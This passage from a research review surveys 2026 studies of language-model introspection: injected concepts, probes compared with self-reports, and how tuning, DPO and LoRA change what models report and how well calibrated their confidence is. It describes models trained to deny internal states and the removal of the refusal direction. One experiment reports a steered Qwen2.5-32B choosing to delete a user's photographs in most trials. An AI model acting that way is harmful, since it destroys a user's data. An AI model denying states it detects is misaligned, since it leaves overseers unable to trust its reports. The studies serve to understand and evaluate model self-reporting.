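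Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 of 64. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell steeply in the last two or three layers.

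The last layers may be suppressing a correct answer, or they may be finishing the computation. The logit lens can't distinguish the two because it treats an unfinished state as if it were final, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test what causes the drop. A misplaced threshold might also explain some of the denials, as it did in the logic test on Qwen3-0.6B, but average probabilities can't confirm this because they don't show how well the scores separate individual trials.

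The controls were mostly reassuring because injections barely changed the answers to factual questions with a clear yes or no answer. But on questions that invite misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of a yes shifted by up to 26 percentage points, so some of the effect may come from a general increase in uncertainty.

The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, and measured how much its choices, read from a late layer, revealed about the true concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66. With that prompt, the model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such a result may show only that the injected concept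 persists, not that the model recognises it as injected.

The rise to 39.9% also depends on the prompt and the model. Across 24 prompts, accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection ranged from 50%, the same as guessing, to 84%. The best prompt replaced the document on introspection with meaningless filler text and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer that question because the concept is still active, without detecting that anyone put it there. For Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

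### Eight models that report nothing

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, by Emilio Ferrara, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' hidden states as they processed ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. Each altered run had a matching sham run with no alteration.

No model told the two apart. The largest test, with 11,216 pairs of runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave an AUC of 0.5007. The test was large enough to show that any effect is tiny, and Ferrara put the advantage over guessing at less than 0.0015. That bound depends on how one scores unreadable answers. Counting them as no evidence of detection, instead of discarding them, shifted the estimate by far more than the effect itself and made it negative.

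Probes at the altered layer detected the intervention with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Probes at later layers made no errors on 48 test cases, so the information was still present close to where the model forms its answer.

When a model detects no interventions, it could also mean that the test can't register a correct report. To rule this out, Ferrara used LoRA to train a copy of Qwen to report this kind of intervention. On vectors it had not seen in training, the copy reported all 100 interventions and raised no false alarms in 100 sham runs. This known positive shows that the test can register correct reports, but not that the original model had the ability to make them.

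The one sign of the intervention in Qwen's own output was its stated confidence, which tended to be lower afterward (AUC 0.647). Its yes-or-no answer never varied, so a score based only on that answer would have missed the effect.

These results are compatible with Lindsey's. The interventions didn't represent a concept that a model could name, and even Opus 4.1 rarely noticed random vectors. Ferrara's main test also altered only one layer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest that a different prompt might have helped models detect more of the interventions.

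A follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), injected something more meaningful, a direction that earlier researchers had found to separate descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear and sadness. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B wrote answers to neutral tasks while the direction was active. They then had to choose what had changed from five options, which were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

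The two smaller models almost never chose pain. The highest rate was 4 of 120 trials, for Llama at the strongest dose under one wording. A copy that was given only the altered text chose pain in 3 of the same 120. Qwen2.5-32B never chose pain in 2,880 trials with an injection. Yet a probe at the point where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

The injection also influenced the model's choices, so its effect went beyond a trace that a probe could find. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction injected and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

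The label "pain" may be wrong, however. When Ferrara had a model complete "I feel:" with this direction injected, it used words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but never words for physical pain. A model with accurate access to the state might have chosen a different option. But a wrong label doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B, in its standard form, answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports. Keeping the injection active during the question made little difference at about the dose the earlier researchers had used, and pain was named in at most 1.9% of trials.

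### Finding the altered sentence

Asking a model where a change occurred avoids its bias towards answering yes or no. Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, injected a vector into the words of one, and asked which sentence had been altered. Guessing is right 11.1% of the time. OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could track how both the probe and the model's answer changed during training.

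| Stage of training | Layer altered | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

All three rows use an injected vector four times as long as a typical hidden state. The gap falls from 87 points early in training to less than 10 in the finished base model, so the model learns to report the location before any instruction tuning.

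The early gap is not good evidence that the model has self-knowledge it fails to express. At 8.4 billion tokens, the model had completed only about 0.15% of the steps in its main training stage and may not have been able to follow the question. The probe had 288 labelled examples and didn't need to understand the question.

The gap depends heavily on the test. In the last two rows, which are for the same finished model, moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 increases the gap from 10 points to 45. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 for the main comparison because the model's answers were most accurate there. Layer 0 is also closest to the input, so an injection there may resemble a change to the words themselves, which could be easier to locate for a model that has learned to read text.

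Before training, when the network had random weights and couldn't read the sentences or answer the question, a probe still identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 11.3%.

This happens because attention at the last token mixes in information from all the earlier tokens, even when the weights are random. A large vector added to one sentence therefore changes the hidden state at the last token in a way that depends partly on where the sentence is. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn this pattern. When Rubin and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the altered sentence, the change at those tokens disappeared.

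A probe's success in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model represents changes to its own state, because the probe can locate the injection from the trace it leaves. An untrained network is a useful baseline, like the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed. That baseline doesn't account for the whole score, since accuracy rose from 37% to 98% early in training. But an injection of the same relative size may disrupt trained and untrained networks differently, so the gain in accuracy isn't a clean measure of what the model learned.

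### Introspection or a reaction to something unusual

Singh and colleagues object that the usual test can't distinguish two explanations for a correct report. On every trial with an injection, both someone has altered the model's activations and the model is in an unusual state, so a model that detects only the unusual state would pass.

They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with the concept. When the models had to choose between reporting an injection and reporting nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected many real injections and rarely raised false alarms on normal trials. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed.

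The researchers then let the models choose between a change to the prompt, a change to the activations and no change. Llama did little better than guessing and mostly chose a change to the activations. Qwen3-32B mostly chose no change. Gemma-3-27B also passed the original test and failed this one.

A model that confuses the two causes is still partly right, because the obsessive prompt does make the concept prominent in its hidden states. Its mistake is about how the concept got there. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They conclude that passing the original test is not enough to show introspection, but they do not conclude that models are incapable of it.

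They would also require what they call second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. They give the example of a rule that lacks this and just prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain length. Its reports could be very accurate, although it doesn't represent the state as its own. Researchers can't distinguish such a rule from real self-monitoring by accuracy alone, so they also have to examine the mechanism.

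Other tests suggest that some models can distinguish an injected concept from their input. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence and name a concept injected while they processed it, both at rates well above chance. In 34.7% of trials in *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma-3-27B named an injected concept without claiming to see it in the image. These tasks are easier than Singh and colleagues' test because the model can check the sentence or image, and doesn't have to work out whether a prompt or an injection caused a thought.

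*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) gave three models a list of ten labelled tokens and injected a concept into one token or none. Each model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". Only the first token of its answer counted, so it couldn't use its own output as a clue. The table averages results over six sets of labels.

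| Model | Correct position, with injection | Correct "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The test used only concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so scores for ordinary concepts would be lower. The choice of labels also affected the results. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

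The attention step in each layer has many heads, which separately gather information from earlier tokens. Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports.

To separate these roles, they ran the models without an injection and replaced both groups' outputs with those from other runs. The gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection. The models then answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads' outputs still carried a position.

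This also suggests why models miss some injections. For concepts that the models located well, the change in what the gate heads attend to was only 8% to 22% larger than for other concepts, but it lined up 20% to 80% better with what those heads look for. A large injection can therefore go unreported if the gate heads respond to it poorly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Gemma-3-27B, in which signs of an injection suppress the model's default answer of "no", and links it to post-training.

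Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is not an alternative to introspection. They argue that, by Lindsey's criteria, a model has introspective access if an internal change causes its report, the model doesn't infer the change from its output, and the report isn't a direct translation of the injected state. Reporting a position meets the last condition because a vector for "volcanoes", for example, doesn't contain the number 6. The head experiments also trace part of the route from the internal change to the answer.

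This doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition. The gate heads could work like the rule that reacts to long hidden states, with the router heads adding a location. Without an injection, Zou and colleagues did replace a token with the concept's own word, and the models rarely picked it out. But another word in a list of words isn't very unusual, so this test is weaker than the gaslight condition. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether introspection requires a model to represent a state as its own, or only to report it through an internal route.

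### Moods that nobody injected

Injections are artificial, and a model may report ordinary states better or worse than injected ones. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied states that arise during conversation. They had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters hold 100 ten-turn conversations each, and trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. They calculated the rating as

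rating = Σ d × p(d)

where p(d) is the model's probability of answering with the digit d. This captures small differences that a single digit would hide.

There is no known true answer here, so the researchers compared the models' ratings with the probes' scores. Over ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the models' ratings of the same states rose. Within conversations, after allowing for these trends, when the probe's score before the question was one standard deviation higher, the rating was only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For the probe's score after the question, the figure was 0.09 to 0.33.

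Asking the question changed what the probe measured. The probe's score at the start of the model's reply differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the start of the reply to the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous response caused an equally large change, so the change doesn't depend on asking about feelings. It may come from the request for a single digit, which calls for a very different reply from ordinary conversation.

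Pushing the hidden states along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings were not simply made up. But they weren't specific to the state in question. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when chance would give about 8. A model's ratings of itself also correlated with its ratings of the user almost as strongly as with its third-person ratings of the assistant. Much of what the ratings measure may therefore be the general tone of the conversation.

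Martorell and Bianchi trained the probes on responses that the models wrote in, for example, a happy or sad manner, so the probes may measure the tone of the writing rather than a separate inner state. When applied after the question, the probe also uses the same hidden state that produces the digit, so it may partly detect the rating itself. That would make the link between the rating and the later probe score look stronger than it is.

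The change after the question doesn't erase the model's earlier state, because attention can still draw on earlier tokens. A model could in principle use them to report its state before the question, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that these models do. The larger models' ratings were no more closely related to that earlier state than the smaller models' were.

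## What does instruction tuning change?

Instruction tuning seems to change how a model uses and reports information more than what it encodes about the text it reads. Probes for information about the input text score almost equally well on base and tuned versions of the same models, but the models' answers differ much more. Tuned models answer more accurately on some tasks and state higher confidence. After one kind of tuning, models also begin to report injected concepts more often than they report an injection that didn't happen.

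Tuning could affect the probe–report gap in three ways, and each would show up differently in the data.

| What tuning might change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The information in the hidden states | Probe scores change |
| How well that information reaches the answer | Probe scores stay the same, but answers separate true cases from false ones better |
| Willingness to report, or the format of the report | The model says yes more or less often, or states higher or lower numbers, without better separation |

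In a yes-or-no test, researchers can measure separation by subtracting the false-alarm rate (how often the model says yes when nothing is there) from the hit rate (how often it says yes when something is there). A model that says yes 40% of the time in both cases scores zero, as does one that always says yes.

### Information in the text and in the answer

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models to make five kinds of yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a scenario is plausible. They trained linear probes to predict the correct judgment from two sets of hidden states, one averaged over the text being judged and the other over the model's answer.

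The prompts put the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples. Probe accuracy varied between prompts by at most 0.7 points either way on the text and 2.2 points on the answer. The models' own accuracy tended to increase with the information in the answer (rank correlation 0.62) but not with the information in the text (−0.15).

Waldis and colleagues then blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction. The models' accuracy fell by 58 points, while probe accuracy fell by 0.8 points on the text and 3.0 on the answer. When they blocked only the text from attending to the instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 4 points.

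The 58-point drop took average accuracy with this prompt from about 66% to about 8%, far below the 50% that guessing yes or no would give. The models must therefore have mostly stopped answering yes or no, which is unsurprising because the instruction had told them to.

Tuning hardly changed the probes' accuracy on the text, apart from a slight rise in the upper layers. Probes did substantially better on the answer for tuned models than for base ones. Scale also had a larger effect on the answer than on the text. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the information in the answer grew by 46% and in the text by 30%. For OLMo 2, the figures were 30% and 20%.

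Waldis and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly changes how models express information they already encode. The results from probing the text support this well, but the results from probing the answer are partly circular. The hidden state at the word "yes" contains that word, so a probe can recover the model's verdict from it. The probes on the answer agreed with the model most often in the early layers, where the hidden state still consists largely of the word itself. If tuning makes the answers more accurate, these probes will become more accurate too.

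### Injection reports before and after preference training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, studies how tuning affects a model's reports about its own state rather than its input. The researchers used Lindsey's test of whether a model can detect injected thoughts. Another language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as a "no".

| Gemma-3-27B | Hits | False alarms | Difference (points) |
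|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40% | 42.3% | −2.7 |
| Tuned | 38.2% | 0% | +38.2 |

When there was an injection, the base model reported it about as often as the tuned model did. The tuned model did better only on trials without an injection, where it stopped reporting them. A stricter threshold for saying yes would normally have reduced correct reports as well as false ones.

Macar and colleagues looked for the responsible stage of training by testing OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model answers to imitate but none to avoid.

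Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It trains the model to favour the preferred answer more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(β[(log p(A) − log p₀(A)) − (log p(B) − log p₀(B))])

where A is the preferred answer, B the rejected one, p the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the frozen copy. β controls how strongly a given shift counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises log p(A) by 2 and lowers log p(B) by 3, the bracket is 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47.

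After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. This may be partly because injections made some replies incoherent. After DPO, it claimed to detect an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one, and false alarms had fallen to about zero.

Macar and colleagues then used LoRA to train the supervised checkpoint in several ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs.

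| Training | Hits minus false alarms (points) | Injection detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Shuffling randomly chooses which answer in each pair is labeled as preferred. The model then trains on the same texts with the same loss but can't learn which answers are better, and almost all the separation disappears. Training on good examples alone doesn't produce the separation either. DPO on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, gave +8.4 points.

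The methods differ much less in the last column. After supervised training on the preferred answers, the model detected and named the concept in 4.6% of trials, compared with 3.5% for the official DPO checkpoint. DPO's clearest effect was therefore to stop unfounded claims.

The training pairs came from OLMo's general preference data, which covers subjects such as code, mathematics and science. Training only on code pairs gave a gain of 8.3 points, and training only on multilingual pairs gave 14.9. Safety pairs gave the smallest gain, 3.8 points with a margin of 2.7. Since pairs on such different subjects all produced gains, preference training may be teaching a general habit, such as not making claims without evidence.

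The size of the effect depends on the settings. With β = 0.5, the difference was −0.3 points. On the Gemma base model, the best LoRA run reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the official tuned model, so something else in the official model's training must account for most of its improvement.

### A new mechanism or a new route

Macar and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside Gemma. They broke down the outputs of its feed-forward networks into separate features and picked the 200 that most favoured the answer "No". These "gate" features are most active when there is no injection. An injected concept activates many other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and let the model say yes. When the researchers injected concepts but restored the gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

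The most important gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning develops the mechanism rather than just bringing out an existing one. But they had selected the gates in the tuned model, so a base model that used other features for the same purpose would also seem to lack it.

Rubin and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 32B, a close relative of the model in the DPO tests, can usually locate an altered sentence under favourable conditions. They point out that this task differs from detection because locating a change requires no threshold for saying yes, so the result need not contradict the claim that detection comes from tuning.

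A reader commenting on a LessWrong summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggested an explanation that would fit both results. Preference training may connect information that the base model already encodes to the model's report. The new gates would then be part of that connection, while the trace of the injection would come from pretraining. Training the same kind of probe to detect injections in the base and tuned versions would help test this.

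### Learned denial

Tuning can also make a model less likely to report what it detects. Developers often train assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings, and a model that has learned this may deny an injection even when it has evidence of one.

Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the "refusal direction" from tuned Gemma's hidden states. This direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests. At a moderate injection strength, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

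A lower threshold for saying yes could explain both changes. Suppose the model's evidence for an injection follows one bell curve in trials with an injection and another of the same width in trials without one. The rates after the removal imply that the means of the two curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the distance was the same before the removal but the threshold was stricter, a hit rate of 10.8% would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which could easily appear as zero in a limited number of trials. The removal may therefore have made the model more willing to report an injection without making it better at detecting one.

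They also used DPO to train five tuned models on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed internal states and the rejected one denied them. When the preferred answer claimed only a functional counterpart to human feelings, separation improved in all five models at moderate strength. Emotional preferred answers sharply increased false alarms, and tentative ones had no effect. This supports the idea that learned denial, and not just a reserved tone, suppresses correct reports.

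Macar and colleagues also trained a single bias vector, which they added at one layer of tuned Gemma in every trial, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training examples covered 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by about 55, with no false alarms. Because the vector was the same in every trial, it couldn't indicate whether a concept had been injected or which one. The rest of the network must have supplied that information, so tuned Gemma had been reporting much less than it could. The test doesn't show that the base model has the same unused ability.

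### Stated confidence in base and tuned models

Studies of confidence find that tuned models sound more confident, but differ on whether this makes the models' reports better or worse. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks and two question-answering tasks. For classification, it compares the confidence each model stated on a scale from 0 to 10 with the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

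| Average over classification settings | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated confidence with token probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.054), but the calibration error is clearly larger for the tuned models. Their stated confidence and token probabilities both tend to cluster near the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate.

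For written answers, Zhang and colleagues measured internal confidence using semantic entropy, calculated from five sampled responses, instead of token probability. The tuned models' stated confidence usually followed this measure more closely than the base models' did. Neither semantic entropy nor token probability is the true chance of being right, so a closer match doesn't guarantee a more useful report.

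*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised average stated confidence in all nine comparisons but reduced its calibration error in six.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
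| School science, base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 33.0 |
| School science, tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | 8.5 |
| Academic subjects, base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 16.6 |
| Academic subjects, tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | 23.7 |

The base model's stated confidence was too low on both sets. Tuning raised it to about 91% on each, which is close to the model's accuracy on the easier questions but much too high on the harder ones. Nearly all of the calibration error comes from the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the better calibration on the easier questions doesn't show that the model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

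Much of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from how confident the base models sounded and how hard the questions were. Tuning also changes the answer probabilities as well as the wording of the report. Proskurina and colleagues found that these probabilities were worse calibrated after tuning in all nine comparisons, because the tuned models concentrated more probability on one option.

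### Judging their own answers before tuning

If tuning mainly improves how models report, base models should already be able to assess their own answers to some extent. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base. After seeing a few examples, the model answered open-ended requests and predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give its answer on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The researchers rated the predictions by

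score = (1 − average error / 9)²

The base model scored 0.63 on one dataset, which corresponds to an error of roughly 1.8 points per quality, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three others. After training on 160 examples, each used 15 times, it scored 0.73 on the first dataset. Llama-3-8B-Base's score rose from 0.50 to 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability is largely present before any targeted training, but the untrained scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If the judge gave a 5 for every quality, random digits would score about 0.53, and a model that always predicted 5 would score 1. On WildBench, where the judge's average for the three main qualities was close to 5, base Qwen scored 0.50. The judge's actual ratings vary, so random guessing would score lower, but always guessing the same number near the middle could still score well.

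A second measure has a similar problem. On the first dataset, base Qwen's five most probable digits included the judge's score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits chosen at random. A fairer comparison would use the five scores that the judge gives most often. The researchers also counted only correctly formatted replies and ran training only once per condition. The results suggest that base models can partly predict a judge's scores, but they don't show how much of this ability depends on the particular answer.

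### Prompts that suit only one version

Base models are hard to test because they haven't learned that a question calls for an answer. A base model might continue "Do you detect an injected thought?" with another question, or with a science-fiction scene in which the answer may well be yes. Even tuned Gemma began falsely claiming to detect injected thoughts when Macar and colleagues presented the test as a story or a conversation between two named characters. A base model's false alarms may therefore reflect how it interprets the prompt rather than what it can detect.

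The researchers gave the base models the conversation as plain text, with "User:" and "Assistant:" before each turn. Tuned Gemma could still detect injections without its usual chat format, though less often, and it raised no false alarms. The chat format alone therefore doesn't explain why the tuned model did better. But the prompt contained no worked examples, which might have helped the base model more than the tuned one.

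Examples can introduce a different bias. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, four examples moved the model's threshold between YES and NO without teaching it much about logic. If only the base model gets examples, comparing it with the tuned model also compares their thresholds. In the 30-model confidence study, the base models got two examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models got instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that very high example scores raised stated confidence, and that identical scores made it vary less. Examples also don't always help. Dong and colleagues gave base models answers labelled with their lengths, but the models' own length estimates were almost unrelated to the true lengths.

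Two studies of how hints in a prompt sway a model's answers use stricter comparisons. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gives base and tuned models the same prompts, so only the weights differ. This comparison still favours the tuned model if the prompt uses a format that only the tuned model has learned. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also tests base models in plain text that ends with a marker for the answer, and compares two models on questions that both answer correctly without the hint.

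The safest design would test both base and tuned models with two kinds of prompt, one that begins with an instruction and one that gives examples. Waldis and colleagues had a prompt with four examples, but they compared base and tuned models using the prompt that begins with an instruction. The base models may have left some information out of their answers because they didn't follow the instruction.

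## Can LoRA fine-tuning make a model report what it encodes?

A small LoRA can often make a model report most of what a probe recovers from its hidden states. In the clearest test, seven open models had to compare numbers written in different notations. Training raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, close to the 96% that probes reached when trained on the same examples. LoRA has also made stated confidence more informative, but success depends on the training examples. In one preregistered experiment, training made a model's stated confidence less informative because the target confidence was high in almost every example.

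### Training on the task itself

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but did poorly when only one was in scientific notation. The dataset had 11,200 questions with numbers of two to nine digits, split into 8,000 for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for testing.

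Before fine-tuning, each model answered the test questions after seeing one worked example. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number was larger.

They then applied a rank-16 LoRA to two of the matrices in each attention step. Attention compares a token's "query" with the "keys" of earlier tokens to set their weights, then uses those weights to combine the tokens' "values". Yuchi and colleagues trained the matrices that produce the queries and values. In a second version, they trained a probe together with the adapter and added its loss to the usual one:

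total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

This probe used the hidden state 90% of the way through the model's layers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Probe, original model | Original answers | After LoRA | LoRA with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
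| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

After LoRA fine-tuning on the same 8,000 labelled questions used to train the probes, the average gap between the probes and the models' answers fell from 39 points to 5. The original comparison was somewhat unfair, since the models had seen only one example.

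Some of the original errors had little to do with numbers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama-2 switched its choice too, so it was copying the position of the example's answer. With up to five examples, all the models improved and most of these habits faded. But even with five, the open models performed close to chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7%, so a habit of choosing one position can't explain all the errors.

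Adding the probe's loss raised accuracy for six of the seven models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 10 more of the 1,600 test questions wrong, few enough to be chance, and Llama-2 gained only two questions. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that improving a model's internal representation improves its answers. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the probe's label, which number is larger, is also the answer the model has to give. The extra loss therefore teaches the same task a second time and more directly, which could help even if the original representation was good enough. They also did not test whether altering the representations while a model was answering changed its answer.

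The training and test questions used the same template, so the adapters might not help with numbers in ordinary text. Probes were also less accurate there. When Yuchi and colleagues trained probes to recover the size of a single number, the typical error for Mistral-7B was 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% in scientific papers. Larger models may also have less to gain, since GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the comparisons correctly without this fine-tuning.

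### Response length, an older example

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used LoRA to train Vicuna-7B to state the length of its answers. They had it answer each of 10,000 prompts four times and used the longest answer's token count, rounded up to a multiple of 50, as the label. The adapter changed only the query and key matrices. The model then had to give the number without answering the prompt, so its estimate couldn't influence the answer.

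They compared the trained model with other ways of predicting Vicuna's answer lengths. One was a small network trained on Vicuna's hidden states. Another, borrowed from machine translation, fine-tuned a model to predict the length from an added token.

| Predictor | Average error (tokens) | Within 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna's own estimate, untrained | 193 | 59% |
| Vicuna's own estimate, after LoRA | 63 | 81% |
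| Small network on Vicuna's hidden states | 73 | 75% |
| Vicuna with a length token | 84 | 72% |
| LLaMA-7B with a length token | 81 | 70% |
| GPT-2 with a length token | 92 | 64% |

Part of Vicuna's improvement may come from learning the unusual target, since nothing in the question indicates that the right answer is the length of the longest of four attempts, rounded up.

The improvement also isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge. With the length-token method, LLaMA-7B predicted the lengths of Vicuna's responses about as well as Vicuna did, and the much older GPT-2 was not much worse. Much of the information needed to predict length must therefore be in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues did not give the other models the LoRA training that worked best for Vicuna, so it is unclear whether Vicuna would still have done better than they did if they had received it.

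Later studies have compared probes with estimates from models that weren't trained to make them. In *OUTLETS*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the lengths of its answers to instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Its average error was 285 tokens, compared with 47 for a small network that used the model's hidden states. The answers averaged 250 tokens, so always estimating zero would have given a smaller average error. Wen and colleagues say they did not reproduce the fine-tuned version. Xie and colleagues' comparison doesn't help here, because they describe the stated lengths as Vicuna's even for other models' answers. The 2023 experiment therefore still appears to be the only one that compares a model trained to state its own answer length with a predictor that uses the same model's hidden states.

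### Training on the model's own success rate

Confidence is a harder target than the size of a number because the right label depends on the model. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers set the confidence the model should state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then used LoRA to train the model to write its most common answer followed by that percentage.

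Cacioli preregistered the method and the criteria for success. The plan was to train only on questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so that training would not teach it wrong answers. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the AUC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 before training to 0.509 after it, so under the preregistered rules the project had to stop.

The filter had caused the failure. Gemma got 963 of the 2,000 questions right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times. Removing questions whose most common answer was wrong took out nearly all the low-confidence examples. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time.

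Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, an exploratory step that was not in the plan. The AUC rose to 0.774. The model now used only two confidence levels, almost equally often, and the reported success rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States 95% | 384 | 114 |
| States 5% | 110 | 384 |

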